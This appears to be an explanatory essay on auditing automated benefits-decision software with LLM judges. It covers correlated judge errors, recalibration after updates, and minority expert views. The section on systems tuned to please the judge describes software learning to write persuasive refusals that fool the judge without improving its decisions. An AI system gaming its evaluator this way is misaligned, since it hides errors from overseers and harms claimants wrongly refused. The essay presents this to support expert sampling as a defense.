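The judge and the software may both be built on large language models that learned from much the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

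When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

They also found correlated errors in hiring, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. That result is less certain because they measured every model's error against the same human rating. If a human rated a résumé oddly, all the models would appear to make the same mistake.

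Adding a second judge may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a cheap classifier that returns only probabilities, alongside language models that reason before they answer. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected such different designs to make different errors. More expensive language models also repeated these errors. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some of the shared "errors" may be cases where the human label was wrong or followed an unwritten convention.

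Averaging the ratings of many automated judges has the same weakness, because it removes random variation but not the biases they all share (*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, 2026). In that study, the judges' ratings of how wordy an answer was correlated much more strongly with its length than human ratings did (0.87, compared with 0.44).

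Having experts review a random sample of decisions is a good way to catch these errors, because the sample includes decisions that the judge passed. If the judge and the software both treat missed appointments as a sign of good health, examiners who don't make that mistake will mark some of the resulting refusals as wrong, and the correction will raise the estimated error rate. This works only for mistakes that the examiners don't share.

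### Systems tuned to please the judge

A supplier that knows how the judge grades can raise its system's score without improving the system's decisions. This may also happen unintentionally, because developers already use AI judges to reward models during training, as Rao and Callison-Burch note. A system may therefore learn what a similar judge scores highly before any inspection begins.

Goldfarb and colleagues publish their standards but keep their test cases secret, so that suppliers can't optimise for them. They plan to keep about 65% of the cases fixed, to allow comparisons over time, and replace the rest. This is sensible, but a system can still learn a judge's general preferences. *JHealthBench-L* addresses the most obvious conflict of interest by adding a second judge when the first comes from the same developer as the system. The evidence that models from different companies make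 some of the same errors suggests that this will remove only part of the problem.

Expert samples offer stronger protection. Suppose 5% of the benefits software's decisions are wrong, and the judge correctly flags 4% of all decisions and wrongly flags another 1%. The supplier then trains the software to write more persuasive reasons for its refusals. The error rate stays at 5%, but the judge now catches only half as many errors, so its flags fall from 5% of decisions to 3%. Anyone relying on the judge alone would conclude that errors had fallen by 40%. In a fresh sample of 500 decisions, examiners would find about 25 errors and the judge would flag about 15, and the correction would bring the estimate back to 5%. Examiners should reach their verdicts from the evidence in the file without reading the software's reasons, because the persuasive writing may sway them too.

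### New versions and old calibrations

Measuring an AI judge's error rates once and reusing them for every system can badly distort comparisons between systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models that answered the same biology questions. The better model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but an AI judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models, the better model came out 33 points behind, and the confidence interval ruled out a tie.

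This happened because the judge was much worse at grading the better model. Its detection rate exceeded its false-flag rate by only 9 percentage points for that model, compared with 38 for the other. The correction divides by this difference, so a small difference turns a slight error in the assumed rates into a large error in the result. A second judge also put the models in the wrong order. The tuned prediction-powered method, with separate expert labels for each model, put them in the right order but estimated the gap at about 15 points.

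An agency should treat a major update to its software as a new system and have experts grade a new sample. It should also report the automated judge's detection and false-flag rates for each version, as Fiedler recommends. Because experts must grade again after each major update, automated judges save less expert time on software that changes every month.

Replacing the judge causes similar trouble. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a particular conversation but stricter on the 34 general ones, so no single adjustment would make their scores comparable. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, for every model tested, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a judge the researchers had matched to physicians. A hospital that switched judges could mistake the resulting drop in scores for a decline in its software. Keeping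 the same judge seems to work much better. When *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated HealthBench's test with GPT-4.1 more than a year later, the score was 0.707, compared with 0.709 originally. If a supplier withdraws the old judge, the agency can first run the new one on the expert-labeled files it already has.

### Minority views

An automated judge that learns one answer per case can apply a narrow majority's view to every similar case. When the panel voted eight to four to let the software count missed appointments, all three members with psychiatric claims objected. If the agency records the result as "acceptable," the judge will pass every refusal of this kind, and the monthly figures will not show the objection.

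Goldfarb and colleagues allow for what they call "reasonable pluralism." When experts disagree for deep reasons, a larger group considers the case, and if that group cannot agree, a majority vote decides. The researchers acknowledge that a single label hides disagreement that may be meaningful, and they plan to mark ambiguous cases in future work.

The agency could instead train the judge to predict how the panel would split, as in jury learning, and have people review the claims on which it predicts disagreement. But disagreement may be hard to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases would divide physicians. Their best model, which used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion, had an AUC of 0.58, and one that used the full text did no better than chance. Other researchers reached 0.78 for retinal photographs, where grading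 is more standardised. Benefits claims may be more like the HealthBench cases because their files are long and varied.

Having the whole panel vote on some of the files in the regular expert sample would be a more dependable check. If 12 members each reviewed 100 files at ten minutes a file, this would take 200 hours in total. The agency could then count how often the judge passes decisions that most panel members from a particular group reject, and ask more people from that group about those decisions.
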